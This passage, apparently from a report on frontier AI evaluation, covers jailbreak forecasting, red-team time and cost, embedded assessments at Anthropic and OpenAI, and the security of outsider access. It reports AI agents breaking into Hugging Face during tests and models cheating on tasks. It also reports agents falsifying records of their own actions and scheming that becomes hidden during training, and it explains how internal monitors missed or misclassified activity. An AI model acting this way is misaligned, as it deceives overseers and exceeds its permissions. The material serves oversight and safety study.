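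Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the models and sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low are the worse kind of error because they make a model seem safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

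Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computing power to calculate. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method predicted correctly 75% of the time when some query would work more than half the time. The researchers also found that an attacker who sends many queries can be almost certain to succeed even if no single query is reliable.

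The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, which Jones and colleagues did not test. Their largest forecasts also covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, but a popular model may receive billions a day. The forecasts are most useful to a developer as an early warning that a filter that has not yet failed is close to failing.

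Ordinary use is easier to forecast. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model from users who allow such use of their data, and had the new model rewrite the final reply. From the results, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). At that rate, a test of 1,000 conversations would have only an 8% chance of containing at least one such reply. When OpenAI tried the same technique on the previous model, whose rates it already knew, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2. However, past conversations won't contain the attacks that people invent for the new model.

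### How long outside testers have had

OpenAI's testing became much shorter between 2023 and 2025, according to press reports. Chivers's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays a Financial Times story that the company had cut the time it allowed from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* compares six months for GPT-4 with sometimes less than a week for newer models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

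Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic gave outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 one week, and that evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 had about as long. They argue that in one to three weeks, testers can often find only the obvious weaknesses. Testers can run public benchmarks and reuse old prompts, but they can't design new tests, build a scaffold to suit the model or repeat the runs that went wrong. Extra documents don't help much because testers don't have time to read them. Deeper access, such as access to log-probabilities, can partly make up for a short testing period.

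Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues make that the minimum for their first two access levels, AL1 and AL2. For AL3, the deepest level, they ask for more than 20 because the methods are newer and there is more to study. In January 2026 they saw no sign that any company had given outsiders more than 20 business days, although the six months reported for GPT-4 would be an exception if outsiders had access for the whole period.

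They also assume that evaluators have enough staff. Two people working for 20 days put in 320 hours. At one find per 2,000 hours, they have about a 15% chance of success. A rule that sets only a number of days therefore allows tests that are very likely to miss.

By 2026 at least one developer was giving outside testers more time. Four private red-teaming organisations started work on GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June and continued for more than a month, according to OpenAI's system card of 9 July. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) shows that a limited group of customers got the model on 26 June, 17 weekdays after the outside teams started. The test therefore passed the 20-day mark after this first release but before general release. OpenAI says it dealt with everything these four teams found before launch.

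AISI tested the same safeguards in several rounds, with OpenAI making repairs in between. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round so far, often within hours, and expects further testing to find similar ones. For testers like these, λ was far higher than one in 2,000. AISI could see the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the filters' verdicts in real time, while an ordinary attacker would see none of these. Fixing each jailbreak did not stop AISI from finding others, and a longer run without jailbreaks from a less well-equipped team would have been misleading.

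Some published reports still omit basic figures. METR (2026) lists the model versions and documents it received for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't give the dates or the hours worked.

### Specialists, generalists and automated attackers

A team with a fixed number of hours has to choose between breadth and depth. *Red-teaming*, a practitioner's essay, uses hacking as its example. Testers who spend all their time on one kind of web attack will understand it well but won't know whether the model would help someone build a phishing site, while those who try every kind of attack will understand the whole field better but learn little about each part. The essay puts the return at about one unit of impact per unit of effort, so testers can't avoid this trade-off until they have better tools.

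Specialists are worth their cost when a test needs deep knowledge. A virologist can tell whether laboratory advice would work, while a generalist may be impressed by a confident answer that wouldn't. Generalists add variety, which makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw that similar testers might all miss. Open challenges bring in the most variety, but few participants succeed. In Anthropic's challenge, only 4 of the 339 participants cleared all the levels. A sensible order is to have a broad group look for weak areas first, then have specialists work on the worst of them. Nobody seems to have measured the best split between specialists and generalists.

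Many companies hire some of this labour from outside. HackerOne, a firm that runs bug bounties, gave operational support for the human red-teaming in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), and several institutes attacked various versions of Anthropic's filters. OpenAI used four outside teams, which combined automated tools with human experts. Most had worked with the company on earlier launches, so they didn't have to spend the first weeks learning how the safeguards worked and spent more of their hours looking for failures.

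Automated red-teaming, in which software or another model writes the attacks, suits jobs that need huge numbers of attempts, such as looking for rare failures or repeating every old attack whenever the model changes. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It tested the best one by measuring how many hacking tasks an attacker could complete with it. With blocking switched off, the attacker completed 83.0%, almost the same as the model's normal 83.6%, so the jailbreak hardly weakened the model. With the safeguards in place at the time, the attacker completed 10.0%, and after further repairs, 0%.

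That zero applies to one attack. AISI kept finding other attacks despite all this computing, which suggests that the automated search had blind spots. This doesn't show that people are better than machines at finding attacks, because AISI had unusual access and may also have used automated tools. But a developer can't treat a large amount of computing as a substitute for outside testers.

Teams that automate their red-teaming also have to choose between cheap and expensive models. For the same money, a cheap model can write 10 to 100 times as many attacks, but the expensive model's attacks tend to be better. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between the two after a small trial of each. They picked the right model in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor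 of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

### What a test costs

Published reports seldom give a test's full cost, but assumed prices allow some rough estimates. At $150 an hour, one person working for three weeks costs $18,000, and six people working for four months cost about $620,000. If an hour on an A100 costs $1 to $2, OpenAI's automated search cost roughly $0.7 million to $1.4 million. Capability tests also need large token budgets. These costs are large for a non-profit evaluator but small for a leading developer.

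Prizes can cost less per hour of testing. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four successful participants in its challenge, or about $15 per hour of all participants' combined time. The figure is low because almost all of them were unpaid, and it excludes Anthropic's staff, the grader and the computing. People will work unpaid for a well-publicised week-long contest, but they are less likely to do so for months or on a dull but important area of risk, so a lasting programme needs salaried testers.

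Some of the labour goes into interpreting the results. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's software tasks, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR calculated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in three ways. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400, and left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement and relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI. A test plan with no spare time for repairing tasks and running them again can use up its budget without producing a robust measurement.

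The developer's staff also have to spend time setting up secure access, answering questions and supervising the outside testers. Charnock and colleagues note that the people who know how to do this may not have the time, and suggest appointing one person as a liaison and using standard terms so that the two sides don't spend the first weeks negotiating.

### Do long tests hold up releases?

Developers can object that a four-month test delays the release by four months while competitors carry on, and that customers, including those who would use the model to defend their systems, go without it. The model may also change so much during the test that testers examine a version the company will never sell. Charnock and colleagues see this as a risk even with 20 business days of testing.

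A larger team can shorten the delay, since twenty-four people put in as many hours in one month as six do in four. But people take time to learn how a system fails, as the late successes in Anthropic's challenge suggest, and designing a new test can take weeks however many people are available. Developers can save more time by letting testers design tasks, build scaffolds and find the first weaknesses on an earlier checkpoint while training continues. When the final model arrives, testers can rerun every successful attack in a few days and spend the rest of the time on what has changed. Developers should count hours spent on the earlier checkpoint only in part, because the final model may have new abilities and faults.

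Testing can also continue after release. OpenAI says it will continuously run automated red-teaming on GPT-5.6 and that outside assessment is continuing. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix for audits, with occasional deep reviews of the parts that change slowly, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and constant automated checks on the parts that change fastest. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

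But attackers also start work on the day of release, and there can be many more of them than testers. The 339 people in Anthropic's challenge put in nearly as many hours in one week as six full-time testers would in four months. Testing after release helps only if the developer finds a failure before attackers do, or can repair it before they cause much harm. A limited first release, like GPT-5.6's preview, reduces the number of possible attackers while testing continues. For a hosted model, it seems a reasonable compromise to start testing early, spend about a month on well-staffed testing of the final version before release, and continue testing afterwards. The case for doing the full four months or more before release is much stronger for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it once it is out.

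Extra months of testing won't reveal a failure that testers have no means of seeing. Their rate of finding it, λ, is zero, so their chance of finding it, 1 − e^(−λ*t*), stays at zero however large *t* becomes. METR gives the example of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misbehaviour was fairly open and easy to detect. If a later model behaved better, evaluators would need to know whether it had improved or had learned to avoid the developer's monitoring. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't show which, because the evidence is inside the developer's own systems.

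## Evaluators working inside the developer

Evaluators need to know how the developer trained a model, what the monitors recorded and how staff responded to tell whether the model behaves well or has learned to avoid the developer's monitoring. Since March 2026, a few evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI with access to internal systems, and both companies have announced larger programmes of this kind.

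### Failures that depend on more than the model

A fault can arise during training and be invisible by the end of it. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed task may reward a model for exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of what can go wrong at this stage. (GovAI, a research organisation, led the work, and its first author also led the proposal for three access levels.) During one part of o3's training, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. At Anthropic, a configuration error made rewards depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes. A model trained that way may learn to write whatever reasoning earns rewards, which gives testers less cause to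 trust that reasoning, but outside testers could read it without ever learning about the error.

Apollo Research warns that scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, can increase during training and then become hidden. The model may stop writing down the relevant reasoning, or learn to make it sound harmless. Testers would have to compare checkpoints from the middle of the training run to notice. The developer's own tests may also miss the problem. Anthropic found no severe misalignment when it ran its automated alignment tests on a reward-seeking model it calls Hacker-Opus, although that model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face.

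How much harm a model can do also depends on where it runs. Developers' staff use AI agents to write code, run experiments, and train or monitor other models. These internal agents may have fewer guardrails than the public product, and some can access model weights, production code or the systems that launch training runs. Anthropic reports that it keeps only some of its internal agents in sandboxes (sealed-off environments). An outside tester can measure how often a model exceeds its instructions in a test, but not what the model could access if it did so inside the company.

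Developers watch these agents with monitors, which are usually other models that read what an agent does and flag anything suspicious. For a monitor to prevent harm, it has to cover the activity, recognise the problem and pass it to a reviewer who acts in time. As a rough formula,

P(stopped in time) = *c* × *d* × *r*

where *c* is the share of harmful actions that a monitor covers, *d* is the share of those that it flags, and *r* is the share of flags that a reviewer acts on before the harm is done. With invented values of 95%, 80% and 70%, monitoring would stop about 53% of harmful actions. If *c* were only 50%, it would stop 28%.

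OpenAI has reported that its monitoring leaves out less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Coverage of all traffic can therefore be high while *c*, which counts only harmful actions, is low. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more tests and training.

The other two terms also depend on details inside the company. METR found that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read the agent's reasoning, and 52% when they could not. Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated the stages of its pipeline in which software summarises flags and people review them. It also sometimes changes the filters that discard flags, without checking how many real problems the new filters discard. An evaluator needs to see the review queue, or talk to the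 people who work through it, to know whether the company follows any written policy on prompt review.

### What evaluators gain by being inside

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators should be able to see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see, and that the developer should give a specific reason whenever it refuses a request. They recommend starting with how the developer monitors its agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models stay aligned throughout training and use.

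Evaluators with infrastructure access can send agent activity through the live monitoring pipeline and check whether a monitor covers it, flags it and gets it to a reviewer. Testing the whole pipeline can reveal faults between components that separate tests of each component would miss. A developer could build a copy of the system for outsiders to test remotely, but the real system's tools, permissions and training environments change so often that the copy may soon be out of date. Live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling the evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter out those alarms. But staff who can see the label know it is a drill, so the test is a poor measure of how they would respond to a real incident.

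Staff can explain things that nobody has written down, such as which alerts they have stopped taking seriously. Evaluators might interview them, sit in on meetings where staff decide whether to deploy a model, or read internal messaging channels. Charnock and colleagues would also ask alignment researchers whether they expect current techniques to remain reliable for three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready. But staff may be less frank with an evaluator in the room, or move awkward discussions to a channel that the evaluator can't read.

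Documents such as incident logs, internal test results and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) let evaluators check the developer's claims. For example, a report may give a high catch rate for a monitor, while the underlying transcripts show that staff tried only weak attacks on it.

Evaluators learn most by comparing written records, what staff tell them, and their own tests. Suppose an incident log lists every serious flag as reviewed within an hour, but an engineer mentions that the queue often runs days behind. The engineer's remark gives the evaluator a reason to doubt the log, which they can then check by submitting a test case and timing the response.

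Evaluators can do some of this work without being in the developer's office. A developer can offer training checkpoints through a remote interface, just as it offers finished models. Apollo Research has suggested that early pilots could begin with evaluators supplying tests for developers to run on their own checkpoints. METR has obtained unpublished information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI by sending them a detailed questionnaire. All three methods are cheaper than a long stay, but evaluators who rely on them see only what the developer sends and have little chance of noticing what it left out. Keeping sensitive work on the developer's premises and machines also avoids sending access credentials over the internet.

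Regulators in some other industries already place inspectors inside companies. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and Anthropic has compared its own programme to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Those inspectors have legal authority, which evaluators at AI companies so far mostly lack.

### METR at Anthropic, March 2026

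In the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. Some kept certain agent activity from reaching the monitors, and others could cause the monitors to misclassify activity that did reach them. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings.

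Three weeks of full-time work is about 120 hours. If "several" means at least three, METR found a new weakness at least once every 40 hours on average, far more often than the once every 2,000 hours assumed earlier for a hard-to-find failure. This suggests that the system had many weaknesses, that inside knowledge made them easier to find, or both, and METR probably didn't find them all.

The exercise left out much of what the GovAI-led paper proposes. It covered whether monitors captured the relevant activity and classified it correctly, but METR's public account doesn't mention a test of whether staff reviewed the flags in time. It was also a one-off, with only a tentative plan for a follow-up. METR's later Frontier Risk Report includes the findings but omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

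### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026

After the Hugging Face breach, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research went into OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team of three initially had two days on site. OpenAI later agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, so that the team could ask questions and address gaps in earlier drafts of its report.

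The three evaluators had six days to go through roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Reading eight hours a day, each would have had to cover more than 8,000 entries an hour. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits, and warned in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details.

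The investigators could not query the model involved, so they could not test an explanation in the most direct way. That would have meant putting the model back into a similar situation, changing one thing and seeing whether it behaved differently. They instead relied on records of what the agents wrote and did to conclude that the agents were largely trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

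The transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity, and in about 7% of those the investigators reviewed, agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own actions. Infrastructure data would have helped the investigators check the transcripts, but they had no direct access to it. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The published report did explain the limits on access and how much the redactions mattered.

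METR and Redwood also ran what appears to have been a separate exercise at OpenAI over the same weeks, from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

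OpenAI received a 61-page report on this exercise, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose whether it had done so, so readers of the summary alone could not tell whether anything important was missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

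### The programmes announced since September

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give an outside review team ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites Reuters reporting that, in the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open to the evaluators' requests.

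Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, as part of a three-tier access system. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement and the terms that Apollo Research published. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

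The table compares the two programmes. A dash marks a term that these accounts leave open.

| Evaluator | Scope | Systems seen | Contact with staff | Duration | What the developer may redact | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, tier 3:** METR, six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | About what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Narrow categories, including customer data, privileged material and architecture details | METR; Anthropic has no veto |
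| **Anthropic, tier 2** | – | More than in tier 1 | – | – | Some information, but evaluators can challenge redactions publicly | The evaluator |
| **Anthropic, tier 1:** SecureBio and others | Narrow reviews; for SecureBio, the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Limited | – | – | – | Anthropic |
| **OpenAI:** Apollo Research, six people | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Pre-approved employees; others through OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Apollo, though facts learned from staff need attestation or independent proof |
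| **OpenAI:** Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | A few models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety cases | None listed in its terms | Six weeks from early December | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may publish nothing on internal-only models | Transluce, within those limits |
| **OpenAI:** METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of its monitors, agreed provisionally | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | – | – | Confidential information | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
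| **OpenAI:** Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, by studying model internals | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | – | Confidential information | Goodfire, after OpenAI's redactions |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the broadest, but Anthropic has given them to nobody else. SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish, while Transluce keeps editorial control over its report on OpenAI. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

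Apollo will test four claims about OpenAI's models:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert human control.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did attempt it, monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

An outsider with a good remote interface could do some of the red-teaming. But Apollo needs training data and earlier checkpoints to judge what training rewarded, and internal records to judge whether a model has already tried to misbehave. Its six-person team also has four months, far longer than most outside testers get with a new model.

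METR's assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Within the access that the two sides agree on, METR will decide what to look for and can revise its searches and experiments as it learns. This freedom may produce good evidence about that run, but the assessment provides little evidence about other training runs or about agents working elsewhere in the company.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less independent evidence than an assessment written for publication.

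### Who may talk, and what evaluators may repeat

Under its agreement, Apollo may publish a finding that draws on an employee's account only if it also establishes the fact independently or obtains an attestation, a formal statement from OpenAI confirming the fact. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody has read a certain kind of alert for a month. Apollo can ask for the review logs and publish its findings. If it can't get the logs, it can ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that it could not reach a firm conclusion about how staff review alerts because OpenAI declined to provide an attestation. Readers would learn that the evidence on alerts was incomplete, but not that the alerts had gone unread.

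There are good reasons for such a rule. An engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the system, and evaluators ought to check a serious allegation before publishing it. But the rule also gives OpenAI control over the evidence that evaluators can't get from logs, and getting that evidence is much of the reason for talking to staff. The rule is easier to defend if evaluators have enough access to check most of what staff tell them for themselves.

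OpenAI also keeps a list of employees Apollo may speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone not on the list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A list helps a company protect secrets unrelated to the assessment, but an employee with a complaint about their own team may keep quiet if the company will hear about it first. By contrast, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to treat the METR team much like colleagues working on alignment risks.

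Such restrictions do less damage when evaluators can describe the limits of their work. Transluce will report publicly what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, though without revealing what they hide. These rights were missing from the summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring. Such rights stop readers from mistaking a restricted assessment for a complete one and make an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing for the developer, but they don't restore the missing evidence.

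For Transluce, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger restriction than the redactions. OpenAI will let Transluce examine at least one such model, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. But the public will learn only about models OpenAI has already released, even though access to unreleased models is one of the main reasons to work inside the company.

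### Redaction in practice

METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research shows that redactions can be extensive even when a developer gives deep access. METR published its report on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that METR drew on staff interviews, informal Slack polls, benchmark scores and data on unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Nobody could have measured the full trend from public products, because some of the models were unreleased.

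METR also reported no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. But according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't check the reasoning. METR said the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted part of the criticism. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That argument has some force, because a report that explained what drives the acceleration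 could help to spread it. But the same argument would justify withholding much of any report on how AI development works.

McCandlish says this investigation began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so METR's new terms may lead to fewer redactions, depending on how Anthropic interprets them. According to press reports in October, Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged material and architecture details. Amodei's September proposal also allowed a developer to remove commercially sensitive information, which could cover almost anything about how the company trains its models. Both versions rule out removing a finding merely because it is unwelcome. METR's right to dispute redactions will matter most where a finding is both unwelcome and commercially sensitive.

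### Has OpenAI given "employee-like" access?

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the programme's own assessors, says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. An employee can talk to any colleague and follow other teams' discussions, and may come across a problem without knowing to look for it.

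Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds two objections. The first is that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The second is that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

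Some of the criticism comes from three safety employees OpenAI had fired, who said they feared the company was retreating from Altman's promise of employee-like access. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knows from the inside how such an assessment works, but he may also have a grievance because OpenAI fired him.

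OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. According to ITPro, OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord it signed with five other companies in September, which calls for independent assessments of the signatories' safety controls.

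The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, and a company may reasonably learn how to host four organisations before giving them access to more of its systems. But Altman had made a specific promise, and Anthropic had announced something closer to it a month earlier. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators and the subjects they will study, and thinks OpenAI may well have met the accord. But he notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's promise, and concludes that the programme does not fulfil it.

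A restricted assessment can still reveal serious faults, as it did when the two researchers examined OpenAI's monitoring in the summer. But if Apollo reports no attempts at subversion during internal use, readers will need to know which records it searched and which employees it could question.

Transluce's six-week pilot starts in early December, so it will run into January 2027. Apollo's four months will probably last until at least mid-March. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not yet settled the details.

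## Giving deep access without causing harm

An evaluator with a company laptop and permission to read training records can lose the laptop or take what they learned to a competitor. Developers fear losing model weights, trade secrets and customer data this way. Some test results are also dangerous, such as a working way to bypass the filters on biological weapons. Testing can harm outsiders too, as became clear in 2026 when models under test broke into the systems of organisations unconnected to the tests.

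### What outsiders could leak

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, weights included, then appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use this case to illustrate accidental exposure. They wrote for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with funding from Google and input from 39 experts. Their framework covers seven security risks of giving outsiders access to a closed model, and one outcome, weaponisation:

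- Theft: an attacker gets a working copy of the model, by copying the weights or by training an imitation on its answers.
- Reconstruction: a competitor learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- Manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by adding a backdoor.
- Bypass: someone gets round the safeguards.
- Exposure: a tester or developer reveals sensitive material by accident.
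- Credentials: an attacker steals a tester's login.
- Persistence: an account goes on working after the test has ended, and an attacker uses it.
- Weaponisation: someone uses the model's capabilities to do real harm.

Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access makes an attack noticeably easier, and "low" means the access helps only indirectly. A dash means they gave no rating.

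| Access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Bypass | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Settings and system prompt | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
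| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and scaffold | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Even plain questioning carries some risk. It rates high for bypass, which developers ask red teams to attempt. Changing a model's internals has the most high ratings, but that row covers both fine-tuning through an interface and direct edits to the weights. A tester who fine-tunes a separate copy, which the developer later deletes, cannot plant a backdoor in the product. Hurel and colleagues themselves recommend sandboxed fine-tuning. A developer that refused all fine-tuning because of this row would lose one of the most useful tests for hidden abilities.

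The ratings are expert judgements and don't measure how often any of these things happens. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real cases behind the framework did not involve evaluators. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want to revise them as evidence comes in.

### What the protections cost testers

The least burdensome protections come from ordinary computer security. Developers can require hardware login keys, give each tester only the permissions the task needs, and set accounts to expire automatically. These measures hinder testers little during the test, but testers whose accounts have expired can't check whether a later fix worked unless the contract lets them return.

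Hurel and colleagues also recommend screening testers and assessing an evaluator's own security before granting access. Screening can take up much of a short test if it starts on the first day, and small organisations may struggle to pass. Brundage and colleagues describe "clean teams", people who see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions. A cooling-off period extends this protection by barring a tester from joining a competitor for some months after the work ends. In a field with few specialists, long cooling-off periods would put off good candidates, so it makes sense to reserve them for people who have seen training methods and other secrets that stay sensitive for a long time.

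A developer that logs and reviews a tester's queries may catch an attempt to copy the model, but it also sees the tester's questions, which could end up in later training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. One compromise would be to encrypt the logs and let a third party open them only if there are signs of theft.

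A clean room is an isolated environment where people can study sensitive material with less risk of taking it outside. The strictest version, in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), would keep model weights in "weight enclaves", networks with no ordinary connection to the outside. Testers who need the weights, for example to study a model's internals, would work inside an enclave, which would run only authorised software and limit how fast data can leave.

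Such a limit protects the weights but also restricts testers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the limit is one megabit per second, an invented figure, and the model has 744 billion parameters stored in one byte each. Copying the weights out would take about 69 days. If the model has 80 layers with 8,000 activations each, and each activation takes two bytes, every token produces 1.28 megabytes of activations. Exporting them for a 1,000-token conversation would take nearly three hours. Testers would therefore have to do their analysis inside, with whatever software the developer had approved, and take out only the results.

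### Running a test that neither side can see

Confidential computing tries to let two parties combine their secrets without showing them to each other. The work happens in an enclave, a protected environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. (This is a different thing from the weight enclaves of the SL5 standard.) Trask and colleagues describe a test of this kind:

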